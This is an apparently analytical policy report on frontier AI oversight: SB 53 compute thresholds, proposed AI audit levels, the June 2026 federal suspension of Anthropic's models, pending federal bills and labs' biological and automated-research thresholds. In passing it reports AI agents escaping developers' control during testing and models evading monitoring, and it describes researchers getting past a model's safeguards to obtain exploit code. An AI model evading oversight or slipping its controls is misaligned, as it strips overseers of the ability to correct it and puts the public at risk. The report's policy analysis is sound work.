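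SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has named this filing as that framework. A promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* is therefore probably not enforceable in the same way, although a false statement about keeping it could still be a violation. The filing is also narrower because it covers only models that meet the legal definitions, which set computing-power thresholds that the *Preparedness Framework* does not use.

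Some commitments are worded so loosely that they would be hard to break. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, and that this "may" include independent evaluators. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties but does not require it to use any, so a lab could make the same statement as OpenAI and then test a model entirely by itself.

The risk process in OpenAI's filing applies to released models but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. SB 53 lists that danger as one example of the internal risks a framework must address, which suggests that the legislature intended a broader duty. A regulator with the power to reject a framework could ask OpenAI to clarify or widen the passage, but SB 53 gives no office that power, so the attorney general would have to argue in court that the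 filing did not comply.

### Which models the compute threshold misses

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing than the 10^26 threshold, which was meant to identify the most advanced models. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has access to the company's training records.

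Suppose a company like Anthropic trains Heron, the invented model from earlier, using 6 × 10^25 operations. It then adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving scores for its attempts at tasks. SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heron's total is therefore 8 × 10^25, which is below the law's threshold of 10^26, so it is not a frontier model.

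If the company later adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and Heron becomes a frontier model. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by dividing one large training run into stages. But the definition does not mention computing used outside the model's own training, such as when a larger model writes the training data for a smaller one. A small model could become much more capable that way while its official total stays low.

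While Heron is below the threshold, the company may still be a large frontier developer because of another model. Kaplan's statement that "most" of the 2026 models fell below the line implies that Anthropic is in this position. Its duties would then apply to Heron as follows:

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to Heron at 8 × 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | No, the framework needs to cover only frontier models |
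| Transparency report at release | No |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | No |
| Incident reports | No, the law encourages them for other models but does not require them |
| Ban on false statements | In part: a false claim about compliance with the framework counts, but one about Heron's own dangers probably does not |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, this part covers the company's less heavily trained general-purpose models too |

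A company that had never started training a model above the threshold would have none of these duties, however capable its models were. Anthropic publishes system cards even when the law does not require them, but a company could abandon this voluntary practice just when a model's results were embarrassing.

The gap also affects incidents. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI, whose models were involved, may not have accepted that account. Even if the models had been above the threshold, SB 53 might not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

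McCandlish said Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June. Heron would be well above that threshold, which is also the one the EU uses to presume systemic risk. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors. But if training methods keep improving, 10^25 will eventually miss capable models too.

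OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pacing development partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss would not work alone, because a limit based only on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before OpenAI's more capable o3. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 had a better loss but scored 137 on an index of general ability, against o3's 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

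Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring. These tests are closer to what the law is meant to address, but a developer can't run them before training starts and might disagree with officials about the results. A sensible law could cover a model if it either exceeded a computing threshold or met the criteria of a capability test. The threshold would give companies early notice, and the test would catch efficient models like Heron.

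California could fix this by updating SB 53's definitions. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to do so, considering whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. Outsiders struggle to check whether a model meets the present threshold because labs usually keep their computing totals secret. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's total, so even well-informed observers may have believed that SB 53 covered models that it did not.

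### Self-reporting, paperwork and the replies

People who want stronger oversight object that a disclosure law still relies on companies to test their own models and report the results. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said California "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 is vulnerable to this criticism because, although it follows a plan called "trust but verify", it gives officials no power to enter a lab, test a model or demand the logs behind a risk summary.

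Bonta's complaint gives the objection some force. According to Xinhua, it alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on the allegation, and many of the incidents may have fallen outside SB 53's reporting duty. But if the numbers are right, OpenAI's public disclosures covered only about a third of the incidents.

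The best reply is that published rules make verification possible. An auditor can't check whether a lab kept a promise it never wrote down, and a court can't fine the lab for breaking it. Penalties for false statements also give employees who prepare the reports a reason to resist pressure to mislead. Supporters largely accept that disclosure is not enough. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

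California has begun some of that work by passing laws to set up a framework for independent audits and a register of AI auditors. In November 2026, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline would help officials respond to an attack in progress, but widening the definition of a reportable incident matters more because the deadline doesn't apply to incidents that the definition leaves out.

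Opponents of regulation complain that disclosure laws create paperwork without making anyone safer. Some of the requirements do look trivial. SB 53 requires every transparency report to give the developer's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports, and a list of languages seems unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. The EU's requirements are heavier. Latham & Watkins says the EU's Code may conflict with companies' existing processes and ways of assigning responsibility.

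Complying with the American laws, at least, seems to cost little for companies of this size. SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a system card, which the main labs already publish. New York requires the same framework as California, and OpenAI's filing shows that one document can also serve as the public summary for the EU. California has barred its cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

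It is harder to tell whether the filings required by SB 53 improve safety. OpenAI describes its filing as an explanation of how its practices align with the law, and does not identify any test or safeguard it added because of the law. For a lab that already published a good deal, the law's immediate effect may have been mainly to make some existing promises enforceable. The benefit should be larger for a lab that would otherwise publish little.

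The state's first incident report, due in January 2027, will give legislators some evidence, but a low count would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the labs had few serious failures, that they did not report them, or that most failures involved no injuries or came from models below the threshold.

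## The case for mandatory audits and a power to stop a model

Supporters of mandatory audits want a law that gives independent experts access to every frontier lab's internal logs. If California's first incident report lists few serious failures, for example, an outsider who had read those logs could explain why. Many supporters also want a government agency or a court to be able to stop a model that is too dangerous.

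In an audit, an independent party checks against a stated standard whether a company's safety claims are true and its controls work. Audits give people better information but leave the decision about a model with the lab, while a blocking power gives that decision to someone else, who may know less about the model than the lab does. A law that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026 requires annual audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A month earlier, with no audit law in place, the federal government had used a blocking power to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

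### Why published claims need an inside check

Financial auditors read a company's private accounts and publish an opinion that investors can rely on without seeing the accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar arrangement for AI safety. Much of the evidence is confidential or takes an expert to interpret, so publication alone can't show whether a safety claim is true. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

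Aviation industry leaders pushed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety rules. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on regulators who let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They also point out that the United States did not require drug companies to get approval before selling a medicine until a toxic one had killed more than 100 people in 1937.

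The comparison with finance is imperfect because accountants have agreed rules for what a company's books must show, while there are no agreed rules for how safe a frontier model must be. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them. Without those, an auditor could do little more than confirm that a lab had kept its own promises.

A lab could also release a model despite a damning audit. The main reason to give an outside authority the power to block a release is that the lab would bear all the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a disaster. In June, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block or deter deployment of a model that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

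### What present assessments lack

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims, such as how much computing power it used in training, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, including the law and industry best practice. This goes well beyond the outside check in the White House Accord.

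No such audits existed at the end of 2025, according to the paper. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They usually tested a model once, although the company might change it soon afterwards, and they paid little attention to how the company made decisions. Their contracts were confidential, and labs could influence the timing, scope and publication of any work that used private information. METR's pilot inside four labs later improved on this, but the labs took part voluntarily.

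Testing one model can mislead even when the test is accurate. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", meaning that the auditor mistakes a part for the whole. Suppose an auditor tests the public version of Heron, the invented model from earlier, and finds it safe. The auditor could still miss several dangers:

- The lab's staff may be using another version of Heron without its safety filters.
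- The lab may relax a filter or connect Heron to a new tool the following week.
- Heron may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when software splits the job into innocent-looking steps.
- The public service may be secure while the weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take them and run Heron with no safeguards at all.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and the way it makes safety decisions.

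### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit can justify. The auditor takes less on trust at each successive level. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost and readiness estimates below, which date from January 2026, are very uncertain.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
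| **Duration** | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Also samples of training and test logs, computing records, decision records and interviews across departments | All models, including their internal workings; authority to examine any system or decision | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections |
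| **Can find** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Can miss** | Any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Entirely new ways to cheat |
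| **Cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Feasible** | Now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose the lab claims that Heron can't help a novice make a biological weapon. An AAL-1 auditor runs separate tests on Heron and reads the lab's documents, but largely trusts what the lab says about its procedures. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the lab's tests, asks staff how they really decided to launch, and checks that the tested model is the one customers use.

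At AAL-3, the auditor also checks how the lab used its computing power. If a large amount were missing from the records, the lab might have trained a more capable model that it had not disclosed. An AAL-4 auditor inspects the hardware in case the lab has forged the records. Brundage and colleagues took this level from the verification of arms-control treaties and think the United States and China might need it to check an agreement on AI safety.

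They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Audits at these levels would catch carelessness better than lying. An AAL-2 auditor would receive information about past incidents and might notice if a lab had disclosed only some of them, as California's attorney general alleges of OpenAI. But a lab determined to hide incidents could leave them out of the records it gave the auditor. A law that required an audit without specifying the level could therefore give the public far less assurance than people would expect.

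### California's licensed auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any lab to hire one. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under AB 1405, from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell a "covered" AI audit, one that checks controls needed to comply with state law. Virginia had already enacted a framework for verification organisations in April, according to Legilist's *HB 797* (2026).

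AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, auditors must state in each report the audit's limitations, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how the company should fix any deficiencies. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the state's registry, according to CalMatters.

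The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that a company does not need an audit to develop or deploy AI. The bill gives auditors no right to enter a lab or see its records. A designated organisation must report to the state every year on its own methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at each company.

SB 813 encourages audits mainly by giving them weight in lawsuits. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could persuade a careful lab to buy an audit as protection, but a lab that expected bad results would have more reason to avoid creating a record that its opponents might use.

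On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 instead of January 2028, and to open the registry during 2027. The order also asked the agency to work with national experts on stronger measures, including stationing auditors inside labs, having them verify risk assessments, and giving frontier models a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Newsom would probably need the legislature to make labs accept audits.

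### How Washington stopped two models in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

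Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known.

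Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The company stood to benefit from that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which allows Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited:

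- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export-control expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- A regulation allows BIS to require a licence when an export might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

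The main legal difficulty is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. A person who sends Fable a question receives an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the government lacked that power. Another difficulty is that the military-intelligence rule applies only to particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country.

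Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence based on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. On this theory, access gradually gives away the technology. But export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein found the government's legal case plausible on 15 June, before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, written with the letter's text available, judged the case novel and uncertain. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

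Lutnick began to relent on 26 June, when he allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

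Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). That approval sounds much like the licensing that Trump's executive order had ruled out four weeks earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

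The government can therefore take an American model off the market within hours, at least until a court intervenes. But this power is poorly suited to safety. The order cut off all of Anthropic's customers only because the company couldn't tell which of them were foreign. A lab that could tell could have kept serving Americans and letting its American staff use the model internally. The order could also have shut out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

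### What the federal bills would add

Three proposals in Congress would give audits or government review a stronger legal basis. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and a bipartisan group introduced in July, would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the requirements would vary with the size of the developer, and coverage would depend on how much a company spends on AI research and development. Spending is a better test than training compute for a company like Anthropic, because most of its 2026 models fell below California's compute threshold.

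*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than it is. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Much of that work happens inside labs, so these audits could cover models that the public never uses.

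Anthropic has quietly offered US lawmakers a draft bill that would require evaluations and create a limited power to block models. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story published by CNA, relays Politico's account of the draft. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each lab and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

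The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the word "imminent" makes the test harder to meet. The reported list also leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons.

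Lutnick's June order would probably have failed this test. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the Amazon technique threatened a disaster on that scale, and Anthropic could have argued that weaker models did the same thing. Anthropic would benefit from such a rule, but so would any other lab facing an arbitrary order. The draft would also bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model. But Commerce sent the June letter, so the exact wording would determine whether it could still avoid court by using export controls.

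The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would rely on government reviewers instead. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A lab would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, according to MeriTalk.

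| | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is review compulsory?** | No | Yes, for covered developers | Yes | Yes, before release |
| **Who examines the lab or model?** | Registered auditors, some with a state designation | Independent auditors | Evaluators registered with Commerce | The NSA |
| **Who pays?** | The lab may, at market rates, but not according to the result | Not reported | The lab may, but not according to the result | Not reported |
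| **What access is required?** | None | Not reported | Periodic evaluation of the lab and its models; details not reported | The model, plus information on training, tests and deployment plans |
| **What becomes public?** | The state's criteria and its register of auditors | Model cards and other disclosures under national transparency standards | Developers' test findings, in some form | Not reported |
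| **Who can stop a model?** | Nobody | No such power reported | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The NSA in effect, unless it misses its deadline |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so they will have more influence over these proposals from January. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed on the main ideas for a law, and Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

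### Too few auditors, with too few clients

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge a shortage of auditors. Few people understand frontier models, information security and corporate governance well enough to audit all three, and the labs can pay those people well to work for them instead. The price of an audit is a smaller obstacle. Most of California's disclosure duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company of that size 0.2% of its revenue.

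This is a good reason to begin with the handful of companies that train the most capable models. An auditor could also hire specialists for part of the work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. A law that required AAL-3 audits of every developer tomorrow would probably produce paperwork instead of real checks. Waiting for enough auditors might not work either, because few people will train for the job if hardly any lab has to hire them.

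Auditors' independence is harder to secure. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after accounting frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. AI auditors would be especially vulnerable to this problem because there are so few frontier labs. SB 813 and Anthropic's draft both forbid labs from tying payment to the audit's result, but an auditor who reports problems could still lose the next year's contract.

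Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the lab to pay for AAL-3 audits. For instance, a regulator could collect a fee from every lab and assign the auditors itself. They also propose a supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's agency will be able to remove an organisation's designation over a conflict of interest, but it won't choose which auditor a lab hires.

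### Reviewers, deadlines and political misuse

A government reviewer is not paid by the lab it reviews, but it may lack expertise. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists, so they favor private auditors supervised by government. But they note that American and British government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release.

The June episode is less encouraging. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved its release. Three days after launch, another part of the government treated it as a national security threat. Either the first review missed something serious or the second decision was an overreaction. Kessler told Congress that the government's assessments of frontier models come from CAISI, the testing office that was struggling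 to keep a director.

The American AI Security Act gives its reviewers 30 days, which can be extended by another 30. If a lab submitted Heron on 1 March, the NSA would have until 30 April at the latest. If it had not finished by then, the lab could release Heron anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by default. The risk would be greatest when several labs submitted models at once.

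Under the opposite rule, though, an administration could keep a model off the market by leaving its reviewers short of staff. A better compromise would let the agency ask a judge for more time if it could show a specific reason for concern. Regular audits would also help. Sixty days is short for a thorough AAL-2 audit, but reviewers could work faster if an auditor had already spent months studying the lab.

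The fear that politicians would misuse a blocking power is well founded. Before June, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. The government later pressured OpenAI too, but with a request rather than an order threatening criminal penalties like the one Anthropic received.

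Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations. But MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reported that he wants such decisions protected from "impulse and political favoritism". Refusing to pass a law would not provide that protection, because the administration has already stopped a model without one. Kessler said his bureau did not need other departments' formal agreement to send the letter, and Lutnick gave Anthropic no published standard for getting its models back.

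A statute could require evidence from an independent auditor, a public definition of the harm and a prompt hearing before a judge. These protections would slow the government down, which could be harmful if a model were already attacking a hospital or power grid. In such an emergency, the law could let the government suspend the model for a few days while preparing its case for court.

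## How clear the labs' safety thresholds are

Self-policing, disclosure laws and audits all depend on the capability thresholds that the labs write for themselves. SB 53, for example, penalises a lab for breaking its own framework, which is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when the lab has reached a threshold. Outsiders usually can't tell, because many thresholds use words such as "significantly" and "severe", which each company interprets for itself. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, and people who knew the evidence well still disagreed about whether the company had crossed one of its most important thresholds.

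### One danger under five sets of rules

All the main labs have rules about biological weapons, so these are the easiest to compare. Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic, for example, amended its policy four times between April and July 2026. The wordings below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025).

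| | Threshold | Test | Safeguard | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (July 2026) | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | No fixed test | Filters on conversations, access controls, bounties for finding ways around the filters, and security measures | What counts as significant help, and which tests show it |
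| **OpenAI**, "High" (April 2025) | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Automated tests, then closer studies with experts | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Whether the help is meaningful and the safeguards sufficient |
| **Google DeepMind** (September 2025) | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | "Early warning" tests, set to raise an alert before the model reaches the threshold | A written safety case before outside release | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
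| **Meta**, "Critical" (February 2025) | The model would uniquely enable an attack that could cause a catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Threat modelling and expert studies of how much the model helps | Stop development | Whether the help is unique, and whether safeguards could work |
| **xAI** (August 2025) | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions about such weapons | A set of restricted questions | No deployment until the rate falls | Which questions to include |

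Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, can guide a biology graduate through most of the work of growing a known pathogen, but gets one step wrong. An experienced technician would notice the mistake, but the graduate might not. Anthropic would have to decide whether this is significant help. OpenAI would compare the graduate's chances of success with those of someone using the search engines and textbooks of 2021. Under Meta's rule, the result could depend on what other companies had released, because Heron would not uniquely enable the attack if a rival's model could give the same help. Under xAI's rule, the result would depend on how often Heron refused to answer, regardless of its capabilities.

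Five labs could therefore read the same transcripts and reach different conclusions in good faith. If a lab compares each model with whatever is already on the market, the threshold rises as the market improves, and a series of small steps could add up to a large danger that no single model "uniquely" created. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed comparison with 2021.

Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, was rewritten in May 2026 and also uses a fixed comparison, with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists. Anthropic defines these terms in unusual detail. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists in the world. The weapon would have to threaten consequences at least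 comparable to those of COVID-19.

But nobody can give Heron to such a team to see whether it builds a pandemic weapon, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from tests on parts of the task and from experts' opinions about the parts it can't test. xAI's rule is easier to check, since anyone with the list of questions could measure the refusal rate in an afternoon. But a high rate would not show that the model was safe, because an attacker could rephrase a question or split it into harmless-looking pieces. A useful threshold has to describe the danger and be measurable, and none of the five biological rules fully does both.

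Anthropic acknowledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It leaves disputes over the policy's meaning to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who may make "judgment calls".

The required safeguards are also open to interpretation. For novel weapons, Anthropic's own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to an attack. Its recommendation for the whole industry is much stricter. Even a well-funded attacker should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably, which would probably require security around level four on the think tank RAND's five-level scale. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that only the company's own plan applies regardless of what competitors do. An outsider who learned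 that Anthropic had reached the threshold would still need to know which set of safeguards to expect.

### How Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best test of whether a more exact definition helps, because it contains a number. The worry is that AI systems could speed up building better AI systems. New models would then arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, and the other dangers the policy covers, including biological weapons, could develop faster than people could prepare for them.

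Anthropic could reach the threshold if its models were able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, it wrote that the model did not seem close to this, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The threshold also covers a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

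1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The doubling must hold against the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also hold against the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
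3. If the trend continued, it would seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a lab uses 3 times as much computing power as the year before and its methods become 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a lab that achieved that in one year would be progressing at double the normal rate. At *r* times the normal rate, the yearly gain is 9 to the power *r*, which is about 17 for a rate of 1.3, about 76 for 1.97, and 729 for 3.

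So doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily be enough. If engineers wrote code twice as fast but each experiment still occupied the same computers for a week, the models would improve less than twice as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate is based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It assumes that the newer code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

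An estimate like this might have met the threshold in the February version of the policy, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Within weeks of publication, readers pointed out that this wording was ambiguous. In April, Anthropic accepted that people could read it as doubling researchers' productivity, said it had meant doubling the progress in capabilities, and changed the text to say so.

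In July, Anthropic also decided that AI tools could make research three times as fast as it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, if the easy discoveries had run out and models kept improving at the usual pace. It reasoned that this steady trend might continue. The decision fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of a runaway process, but it also means that a lab could come to rely on AI for most of its research and still be below the threshold. Anthropic added in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

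### What Anthropic and METR estimated

Anthropic had trouble showing that its models were below the research threshold even before the question became close. In February 2026, it conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report that month relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but largely because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it did not think the report itself had established this.

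Anthropic's August risk report covered the situation as of 15 July. The company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed (Benzinga, 2026). In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

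In Anthropic's own example, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold gain in a year. That gap is far too small to matter for safety, and much smaller than the error in any of these estimates. "Less than 2" was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative to the public. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

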